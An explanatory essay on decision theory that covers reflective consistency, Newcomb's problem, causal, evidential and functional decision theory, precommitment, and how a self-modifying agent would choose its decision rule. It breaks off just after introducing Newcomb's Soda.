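# Reflective consistency and could/should agents: choosing a decision rule an agent would keep, and why to build an agent that weighs options

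## Decision rules, policies and the two design ideas

An agent is reflectively consistent if, after thinking about how it makes decisions, it does not wish that it used a different procedure. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. It matters most for agents that someone designs, or that can redesign themselves, because the designer or the agent can then change the procedure.

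A related idea concerns what sort of agent to design. A could/should agent lists the actions it could take, estimates what would follow from each, and takes the one with the best estimated outcome. People do roughly this some of the time, and so do chess programs. The reason to build an agent this way is less obvious than it seems, because a fixed table of responses might produce the same behaviour.

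The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still follow it later. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction that is central to much of the later argument. The philosopher Edward McClennen wrote about choices spread over time in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). People thinking about artificial intelligence raised the design questions. Salamon (2009), in *Decision Theory: An Outline of Some Upcoming Posts*, raised the puzzle about could/should agents on the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, defined reflective inconsistency and used it to argue for a new decision rule.

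### Expected utility, rules and policies

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to assign these numbers. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok's number comes from comparing a sure trip there with a lottery whose only prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If you would like the two equally when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok gets 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could get 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, but Bangkok would then have to get 4 to keep the relative distances the same.

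The expected utility of an option is the utility of each outcome it might lead to, weighted by the probability of that outcome:

EU(option) = p₁ · u(outcome 1) + p₂ · u(outcome 2) + …

The orthodox advice is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility, the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This is enough for most everyday choices. The disputes below are about which probabilities to use.

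A decision rule is the procedure by which an agent turns beliefs and preferences into an action. An action is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy is a complete assignment of an action to every observation the agent might receive, including those it never does receive. Take a traveller who hears a forecast of either rain or dry weather and then takes an umbrella or leaves it. Say that carrying the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and that going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The two forecasts are equally common. Rain follows a rain forecast 75 percent of the time and a dry forecast 10 percent of the time. With two observations and two actions there are four policies:

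| If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is dry | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| take | take | 8 |
| take | leave | 8.5 |
| leave | take | 5.25 |
| leave | leave | 5.75 |

Here the traveller makes the same choices whether they pick a whole policy in advance or wait for the forecast and then pick an action. After a rain forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 2.5. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 9. Both methods therefore lead the traveller to take the umbrella after a rain forecast and leave it after a dry one. The two methods can disagree when something else in the world responds to what the agent would have done on the other observation, as a good enough predictor might but the weather does not.

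Nor does a policy reveal the rule behind it. One traveller may work out the expected utilities each morning, while another obeys a note on the door that reads "rain: take; dry: leave". They have the same policy and behave identically. (Notes on doors get long, though. Ten possible observations and two actions already allow 1,024 policies.)

### Newcomb's problem and two rival rules

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. You face two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Some time ago, a predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. The predictor has since left, and nothing you do now can change what is inside. In Yudkowsky's version, you have also watched the predictor play a thousand such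 games with people like you and forecast every choice correctly.

The argument for taking one box is that everyone who did so got $1 million, while everyone who took both got $1,000, and you would rather have the million. The argument for taking both is that the million is either already in the opaque box or not. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back and that a friend who cannot signal to you is looking in. Whatever she sees, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. This second argument relies on dominance, the principle that if one act is better than another in every state of the world, and your act has no influence on which state holds, you should choose the better act.

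Each argument has a general decision rule behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things are. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act from whose causal effects you expect the most. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the two side by side in a way that isolates the disagreement. With a for an act, s for a state of the world and V(a, s) for the value of doing a in s:

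EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(a, s)

CDT(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) · V(a, s)

Both sums run over all the states. P(s | a) is the probability of s given that you do a, so your act counts as evidence about s. P(a □→ s) is the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do a, s would hold", which CDT interprets causally. A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if some condition, possibly a false one, held.

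If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of chooser, and utility is money, then under EDT taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. With these sums, EDT favors one box at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. Under CDT, the probability q that the box is full is the same whichever way you choose, because your choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of q and however accurate the predictor is.

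So the dispute is over what to hold fixed when you imagine choosing otherwise. Salamon also describes disagreement about Newcomb's problem as disagreement about which counterfactuals belong in the question of what someone "should" do. The computer scientist Gary Drescher has tried to weaken the intuition that only effects count. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, asks us to suppose that the universe is deterministic and to consider a peculiar property of its state a billion years ago, which is that the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up now. If Drescher would like the ancient state to have had that property, raising the hand is enough. Nothing in the past changes and no cause runs backwards, yet it would be odd to keep the hand down because the past is out of reach. On this view, Newcomb's million is in the same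 position as the ancient state. Drescher admits that the argument appeals to intuition and lacks a worked-out theory of the "would be if" relation it depends on. That is a large gap, since a defender of CDT can accept everything about the raised hand and still deny that choices should be based on this relation.

EDT also gives verdicts that seem wrong. In the smoking lesion case, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is therefore evidence that you have the lesion, so under EDT you should abstain, which strikes most people as superstition. CDT gives the sensible answer in this case but has trouble with another. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow, and you know that he works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. You can stay, or lose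 a night's sleep fleeing to Aleppo. Under CDT, each option looks worse the surer you are that you will take it, so there is no stable recommendation. Kocurek, who accepts CDT, notes that philosophers dispute whether these verdicts are problems for the two theories.

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how choosing a policy differs from choosing an action. Both boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version, the predictor simulates what you would do on seeing a million in the larger box, and puts the million there only if the simulated you takes that box alone. There are two observations (larger box full, larger box empty) and two actions, so again there are four policies. If the predictor makes no mistakes, both policies on which you take only the full box earn $1,000,000. Taking both boxes whatever you see earns $1,000. Taking both when the larger box is full, but only the larger box when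 it is empty, earns nothing. Yet once you see the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, and here CDT and EDT agree that you should. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that two-boxing is rational and that almost all the people who irrationally take one box leave much richer. Drescher concludes instead that a person should take only the larger box, even with the million in plain view. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it adds once the situation is given, or to judge a way of choosing by how its users fare. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, takes the second approach. Its user chooses as if fixing the output of a decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

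### The prisoner's dilemma

The other standard case needs no uncanny predictor. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect", without communicating. Each cares only about their own winnings, and they play once. With Drescher's payoffs, in dollars and with your own first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| You defect | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

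If the other player cooperates, you get $100 by defecting and $99 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays a dollar more either way, and your move doesn't affect the other player's, so under standard game theory you should defect. Two players who reason this way get $1 each.

The argument for cooperating adds the assumption that both players are competent enough to find the correct solution and know this about each other. Then whatever you correctly conclude, the other player concludes too, much as you can predict someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself. So the only possible outcomes are 99 each and 1 each. Drescher concludes that you should cooperate for the sake of what the other player would then do, even though you have no influence on it.

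If r is the probability, given your choice, that the other player makes the same one, then by the EDT formula cooperating is worth 99r and defecting is worth 100 − 99r, so cooperating is better once r exceeds about 0.505. Between two strangers, though, there may be no good reason to give r any particular value. Drescher concedes that the assumed symmetry may seldom occur in real life and knows of no satisfactory treatment of players with limited rationality.

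### Plans that last until their time comes

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to a later action. In Newcomb's problem, adherents of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to taking one box if they could do so before the predictor looks. The causal reasoner would do so because they expect the binding to cause the million to be there. A rule seems defective if its user would pay to be prevented from following it. A simpler kind of inconsistency helps explain the defect.

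An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best earlier. Strotz showed how easily people fail at this, even when nothing surprises them. This can happen when they weight a pleasure by how far off it is. Suppose you weight the present year at 1, next year at 0.5 and the year after at 0.4, and can have either 10 units of enjoyment next year or 15 the year after. Today the later option scores higher, 6 to 5. A year from now, the sooner option will score higher, 10 to 7.5, and you will drop the plan, although you have learned nothing new and still weight delays the same way. Strotz proved that such an agent will in general keep its plans only if the weights shrink by a constant proportion per unit of time, λ(t) = kᵗ, which he called the harmony case. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the later option scores higher both today (9.6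 to 8) and next year (12 to 10).

Strotz describes two remedies for people who foresee their own backsliding. The first is to precommit. His own example was a salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. The famous example, which supplies his article's epigraph, is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. The second remedy is to reject any plan one will not follow and choose the best of those that remain. McClennen credits Strotz's article with the distinction between myopic choosers, who do not foresee the reversal, and sophisticated ones, who do.

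A sophisticated chooser treats their own future choices as fixed and plans around them. McClennen contrasted this with the resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and later carries it out because it was the plan, without needing to be bound to it. The sophisticated chooser has to spend resources on binding themselves, or settle for a second-best plan when they can't, while the resolute chooser does neither. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes, illustrates the difference. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink, tomorrow afternoon, a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A sophisticated chooser foresees that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink, so they cannot sincerely intend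 to, and they get nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, collects the money and then drinks the toxin.

McClennen and David Gauthier, another philosopher, hold that drinking is then rational, because rationality means deliberating in the way that serves you best, and you are served worse by a way that never lets you stick to a plan when carrying it out would leave you worse off. Many philosophers find this unbelievable, because by the afternoon the money is already in the bank and drinking the toxin can only make you ill for a day. The dispute closely resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. In both, a payment depends on what you are disposed to do, and by the time you act, the act can only make you worse off.

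### Wanting a different rule

An agent may be willing to give something up to bind itself even when it is not dynamically inconsistent. Yudkowsky takes an example from McClennen in which nobody's preferences reverse. In plainer labels than McClennen's, one player first chooses whether to trust or play safe, and a second player then chooses whether to honour that trust or exploit it. If the first player trusts, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3 when the second honours the trust, and they get 1 and 4 when the second exploits it. If the first player plays safe, they get 3 and 1 when the second does not exploit, and 2 and 2 when the second does. The second player gains by exploiting in either case, so the first player, foreseeing this, plays safe and each gets 2. If the second player could give up 0.2 to make a binding and visible promise to honour trust, the first player would trust and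 the second would end with 2.8. The second player prefers exploiting both before and during the game, but would still do better if known not to exploit.

A causal reasoner can give the same account of Newcomb's problem. They want both boxes beforehand and afterwards, and only wish the predictor had expected them to take one. Their preferences never reverse, so it is at least disputable whether they are dynamically inconsistent. Yudkowsky responds with a broader criticism. He calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes for a different one, judging by its present rule and preferences rather than an outside standard of good reasoning. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes its future self would decide by another rule. But an agent can wish for another rule without its preferences ever reversing, so not every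 reflectively inconsistent agent is dynamically inconsistent.

An agent can be reflectively inconsistent without acting on its wish for a different decision rule. An artificial agent with access to its own source code could rewrite itself, and what a causal reasoner would write is a separate question. But a person who cannot rewrite anything is still reflectively inconsistent if they think about Newcomb's problem in advance and regret not being a one-boxer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this notion is less formal than Strotz's. No general method existed in 2010 for computing the expected utility of having a particular decision rule, so one could demonstrate reflective inconsistency only in particular problems, by working out what each rule would do and what would follow. He also does not treat it as proof of irrationality, since an agent might wish to reason badly simply because someone offered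 it a fortune to do so.

### Whether to deliberate at all

All of this assumes an agent that weighs options. Drescher gives a simple example, a creature in a simulated world with fruit on one side of it and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything the creature will ever do. Still, the creature works out that it would get the fruit if it went one way and fall if it went the other, and it goes for the fruit because of that reasoning. This makes it a could/should agent, and going to the cliff is one of its "coulds" even though the program guarantees that it never will. Drescher claims that a designer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would build this process in, since such agents do better than ones that act at random or conclude that nothing is worth doing. That is true, but random and fatalistic agents are easy to outperform. A creature that doesn't consider alternatives and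 is simply wired to walk toward fruit and away from edges might do just as well.

Salamon asks you to imagine designing an agent called Joe to earn money for you. You have to choose which decision rule Joe follows, if any, and the choice can be worth $999,000 to you if Joe is going to meet Newcomb's predictor. You also have to choose whether Joe should deliberate at all. If the predictor considers only what Joe will do, a Joe with no concept of an alternative, wired to take opaque boxes and leave clear ones, earns the same million dollars as a Joe who reasons his way to that action. Your choices depend on your own decision rule, so makers with different rules may well build different Joes. An agent that can rewrite its own code faces the same choices in designing its future self.

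## A causal reasoner that can rewrite itself before Newcomb's problem

Suppose a program follows CDT and can edit its own code. On Monday it learns that a predictor will scan that code on Tuesday, fill the boxes overnight and present them on Wednesday. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) has been right in 99 percent of its forecasts, and we can use that figure to work out what the program should do on each day.

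On Monday the program still controls the code that the predictor will read, so the forecast is one of the causal effects of editing. If only money matters, the two candidates compare as follows:

Code that takes one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Code that takes both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

By CDT's own standard, the program should rewrite itself before the forecast to take one box, and should pay up to $979,000 for the chance to do so. By Wednesday the forecast has already been made, so a program that never rewrote itself takes both boxes, which are worth $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever that box holds. This choice is also right by CDT's standard, and the program's preferences and decision rule are the same as they were before the forecast.

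Causal theorists have to accept that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion, at least before the prediction is made. Many defenders of two-boxing treat the two as the same problem. In both, something the agent can't affect when choosing determines whether they get the large prize, and the agent then takes or leaves a sure gain worth $1,000. But Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner two ways to bind themselves in advance, one to take a single box and the other to give up smoking. The reasoner eagerly accepts the first, because it makes the million much more likely to be there. They refuse the second, because they would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure without changing whether they have the lesion.

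A causal reasoner could still refuse the rewrite. Yudkowsky recalls Isaac Asimov's remark that he would take only the box with the thousand dollars. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum could make up for losing it. This agent never wishes for another rule, but only because it values having its current rule above everything else. An agent that wants only the money does not have that reason to refuse.

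### What the program turns itself into

The smallest edit that would do the job keeps CDT and adds an exception for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky stops short of predicting this patch, since the program might like some third rule better still. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work out what that third rule would be, using a story in four steps:

- At t = 1 the agent can rewrite itself.
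- At t = 2 someone copies it.
- At t = 3 each copy can rewrite itself.
- At t = 4 the copies play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

At t = 1, a causal reasoner can expect a payoff of 1 if it keeps its current code, since both players will defect, and a payoff of 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, since both will then cooperate. It rewrites itself because it hasn't been copied yet, so the change will cause both players to cooperate.

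Suppose the agent missed that chance. At t = 3 the other copy is a separate machine that the agent cannot causally affect. If p is the probability that the other copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent therefore leaves its code alone and defects. The other copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

An outside programmer who altered only one of the machines after t = 2 would be right to make it defect, since the other machine would behave as before. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent at t = 3 reasons as if it were that programmer. But the agent's copy runs the same code on the same information, so if the agent rewrites itself, its copy does too.

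Here, "optimization target" means an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, the target can change even while the preferences stay constant, because the agent can causally influence less of the world as time passes. The copy's behaviour is an effect of what the agent does at t = 1, but by t = 3 the agent can no longer affect it. A causal reasoner that foresees this change will want to prevent it by writing a successor that always takes the act that would have been best by the causal reckoning made at t = 1.

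That successor does well in predictive problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it, because a causal reasoner chooses its new code by what that code would cause. If a predictor will scan the new code tomorrow, what the agent writes today affects the forecast, so the agent writes code that takes one box from that predictor. But the new code can't change the forecast of a predictor who scanned the old code yesterday, so one-boxing there would only lose the agent $1,000.

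According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and inferred what the successor would be like. The date of the forecast therefore matters less than which agent the predictor examined. If a predictor made its forecast next year from a backup copy that predates the rewrite, the successor would still take both boxes.

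Soares and Fallenstein think this blind spot is dangerous because anyone with the agent's old code can exploit it. In their Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has obtained the original code of a wealthy trading agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself into one that never pays. If the agent would take that chance, the researcher could tell from the old code and would not release the virus.

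A causal reasoner declines the rewrite, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. If the researcher is going to conclude that the agent pays, the virus is coming regardless, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent certain of this would expect to lose $50 million by accepting the rewrite, so it would pay $49 million to avoid it. Any successor it had written for itself earlier would reason the same way, because the stolen code is older than the successor.

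This is a weaker objection to CDT than it looks, because a defender of CDT can accept all the figures and say the agent was just unlucky to have its code stolen. The claim that a late rewrite would have protected the agent assumes that the agent's choice determines the researcher's conclusion, and the defender already rejects the same assumption about Newcomb's predictor. The copying story shows two things that do not depend on this assumption. CDT supports opposite edits at t = 1 and t = 3, even though the game and the agent's preferences are the same. And an agent that starts with CDT will not rewrite itself to use FDT, because it will never write a successor that responds to forecasts older than itself.

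### From self-replacement to a verdict on the rule

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to the question of whether to adopt it. A rule that passes this test is self-recommending. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) makes the test precise using comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. Given some beliefs and preferences, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its users would actually carry out are among those it ranks highest.

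An agent may fail this test without discrediting its decision rule, because it expects to forget which way a coin landed, to stop caring about other people's happiness and care only about money, or to give in and drink if it goes to the bar. Meacham excludes such agents and finds that both standard rules still fail. EDT fails on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where agents who follow it take both boxes and mostly end up poor.

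In his example for CDT, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that infinitely many offers fit into two minutes. Each piece's value to her equals its size, but if she accepts infinitely many she will have to leave Eden, which has a value of −10 to her. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. By CDT's own standard, a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would have been better, with a value of almost 1. The case is exotic, but it shows that CDT can fail to recommend itself even without a predictor.

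According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Gauthier had already used decision theory to study when people should change their dispositions to choose, given what they prefer. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it when the time comes.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument against CDT. Before the scan, a causal reasoner would pay to be bound to take one box. But the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it, so an agent that reliably takes one box gets the same benefit without paying. FDT agents take one box without being bound, and in general they act as they would have bound themselves to act. If a decision rule is meant to get its user as much utility as possible, a rule its user would pay to escape is the wrong one, provided a better one exists.

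Yudkowsky had defended part of this in 2010. In observed games, people who commit in advance to taking one box do no better than those who decide to take it at the last moment. A causal theorist will object that only the first group causes the million to be there. Yudkowsky replies that we make decisions for the sake of their outcomes, so a difference that never affects the outcome should not count.

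Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the apple case in 2004, resist the argument by blaming Eve's circumstances. They said the case shows that the ability to bind oneself is useful. CDT would let Eve bind herself to stop after some number of pieces if she could, and they don't count her inability to do so against the theory. Meacham disagrees, because an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem with more options, and doing well in that problem does not excuse CDT's bad results in Eve's. Omniscience would be useful too, but the fact that an omniscient agent would have avoided a rule's bad results does not excuse them.

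The excuse would work if every decision rule led to disaster without binding. Meacham shows that this is false by constructing a rule that doesn't, cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do, judging by their initial beliefs and preferences. He also notes that binding does not always help a causal reasoner. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can affect it, so a causal reasoner with perfect powers of self-binding will still take both boxes.

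### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The standard defence of CDT accepts that one-boxers get rich but denies that this shows one-boxing is rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named after the one-boxers' taunt, the philosopher David Lewis argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million for them to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made much the same argument in 1978.

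Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that causal theorists can hold their position consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares say it begs the question. A rule of always picking the alphabetically first option would do very well against a predictor who rewarded it, and we could fairly dismiss that success because the rule does badly almost everywhere else. EDT also fails elsewhere, in the smoking lesion problem. But FDT agents smoke in that problem and take one box in Newcomb's, so a causal theorist who calls their one-boxing irrational needs an argument other than their resemblance to EDT agents.

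Lewis's answer works for people who first hear of the game when the boxes are already in front of them, but not for the program on Monday, which does have a choice about the million. If that program follows CDT, it makes the choice correctly and gets rich. So the chance to rewrite also weakens the taunt, because the causal reasoners who stay poor are those who could no longer affect the forecast when they first had a chance to act.

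In other cases, causal reasoners end up richer. Meacham describes one that Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A causal reasoner ignores the prediction, since it has no bearing on what causes the result, and bets on the Yankees for an average gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. A user of EDT who hears "you will win" prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one who hears "you will lose" prefers losing $1 to losing $2. They therefore bet on the Red Sox either way and lose an average of $0.70 a game. Over ten games, the causal reasoner can expect to gain $7, while the EDT user can expect to lose the same amount.

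So the fact that EDT users get rich in Newcomb's problem does not show that EDT is correct. The baseball case is a much weaker objection to the rule of doing what one would have bound oneself to do. Before the predictor spoke, even an EDT user would have bound themselves to bet on the Yankees, so someone who followed that rule would win money on baseball and also take one box.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a two-boxer argue that the sign of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. On the causal view, the most anyone can create by choosing on Wednesday is the $1,000 in the clear box, which they get by two-boxing. But on an ordinary causal calculation, the program's edit on Monday creates $979,000, so the test seems to favor both two-boxing and the edit that prevents it.

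### A rule worth having and an act worth doing

Derek Parfit thought such a combination was consistent. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer move him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. If Parfit is right, Gauthier can't infer that an act is rational from the rationality of the disposition behind it. Yudkowsky has causal theorists make a similar comparison with someone offered a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, who might have good reason to acquire the belief even though it would be false.

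The comparison with belief is imperfect. A belief about the colour of the sky is true or false regardless of what the believer stands to gain. It is less obvious that a choice has a standard of correctness apart from how well it serves the chooser, and Yudkowsky sees little value in a kind of reasonableness that predictably leaves people with less of what they want. Causal theorists do offer such a standard, which Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states as the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. This principle directly implies two-boxing. However, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports it for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, where CDT appears to violate it.

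Schwarz's example in *On Functional Decision Theory* is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. If you were the kind of person who refuses to pay, you probably wouldn't have received the demand. But you have received it, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay.

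Yudkowsky and Soares accept the opposite verdict in a numerical example of their own. A blackmailer's program will cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time. Then a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An agent that follows FDT therefore refuses even when it holds the blackmail letter and knows that her prediction was wrong, and so loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Nobody disputes the averages, but people disagree about whether they still matter to someone who is holding the letter.

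Schwarz agrees that they matter to an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime. He accepts that FDT might be the engineer's best choice for purely selfish agents in a world like ours, but he does not think this settles what an agent should do. He thinks a better test of a rule is how well its users do across a wide range of situations, however they came to be in them, and that selfish causal reasoners generally do better on this test. He admits he cannot prove it is the better test.

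Schwarz is also unsure that FDT would always win the engineer's contest. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but that you would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. Suppose also that your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. So if you follow FDT, you have children and are miserable, while a causal reasoner stays childless and is content. One reader objected that the story would be inconsistent if every ancestor were certain to have chosen alike, because the first of them would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had only meant the father's choice was likely to match.

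The engineer could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. Twins who each care as much about the other's prison sentence as about their own will stay silent when the police question them separately. MacIntosh reaches the related conclusion that a person's aims give them reason to change those aims when the change would lead other people to act in ways that serve the original aims. If a preference has effects only through its owner's acts, keeping it is the best way to satisfy it.

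Schwarz concedes that his kinder, prouder causal reasoner would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but says the situation practically never arises. That may be true for people, but it is a less safe assumption for an engineer because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz applies the distinction to binding. He agrees that you should bind yourself before the forecast if you can. But on Wednesday, he argues, you will then be carrying out a plan like an automaton, not deciding to take one box. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box even though it is never rational to decide to do so. On this view, the program's edit on Monday is no evidence against CDT.

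He also doubts that people should commit to one-boxing in case they ever meet the predictor. They might instead meet a demon who puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both of the demon's boxes, so committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. If the forecasts are perfect, being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the demon's, so the commitment pays only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the demon's.

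Yudkowsky and Soares would dismiss the demon as unfair because it rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than the original problem. A reader replied to him that such demons are rare, while people constantly judge other people's character to decide how far to trust them. This seems a better answer than the charge of unfairness. Schwarz suspects that many of those everyday cases no longer resemble Newcomb's problem once we account for people's concern for integrity, reputation and each other.

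Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to reconcile CDT with the pull toward one-boxing by treating that pull as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. CDT could then be right about which act is best, while the agent would have a separate reason to keep to its plan. This works well for a program that made a plan on Monday. It is harder to apply to the two copies at t = 3, which have no earlier plan to keep to, only one they would have made.

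### Spohn's causal case for one box

The causal theorists discussed so far all agree that someone who still has a choice on Wednesday should take both boxes. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, holds that CDT itself supports taking one box, given a different account of what causes what in the problem. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality self-pitying.

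In the usual diagram, the act and the forecast each affect how much money you get, and neither affects the other. Spohn adds the decision as a separate item, meaning the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. A decision can exist well before the act. If it exists before the scan, it can cause both the forecast and the act:

decision → forecast → money

decision → act → money

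Deciding on one box then helps cause the box to be full, by ordinary causation forward in time. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a similar diagram in which an unknown earlier factor causes both the forecast and the decision. In that diagram two-boxing is right, because once you know your own state of mind, you learn nothing more about the forecast from your act. The right choice therefore depends on whether the decision itself is the common cause of the forecast and the act.

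Spohn makes the same point with a variant of the smoking lesion problem. If the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a causal reasoner would have good reason not to have that desire, and hence not to smoke.

The proposal is most convincing in Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the offer explicitly requires you to have decided by midnight to drink a toxin. For Spohn, having decided includes refusing to reconsider. The decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and the money far outweighs a spell of sickness, so a causal reasoner should decide to drink. The next day, they drink the toxin without reconsidering.

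Newcomb's problem is harder, because you may hear of it only when the boxes are in front of you. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one box all along and discover this when you deliberate, much as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is serious. A predictor could read a commitment you had never noticed, but the advice to have decided early doesn't help if you look for such a commitment when you face the boxes and find none.

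Schwarz treats Spohn's proposal as a form of binding oneself in advance, which leaves it open to the counterexample of a demon who rewards two-boxers. Spohn's diagram is accurate for the program that edits itself on Monday, and no causal theorist would object to it. But if the predictor made its forecast before the agent existed, as in Meacham's variant, no decision by the agent could have caused the forecast. Spohn's reasoner would then take both boxes, as the successor in Soares and Fallenstein's story does when the forecast comes from code older than the successor.

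## Newcomb's Soda and the Alphabetical Box: when wanting another rule is a fault

The standard version of Newcomb's problem gives users of EDT no reason to want another rule, because they take one box and would have bound themselves to do so. Yudkowsky devised Newcomb's Soda to put them in the causal reasoner's position.

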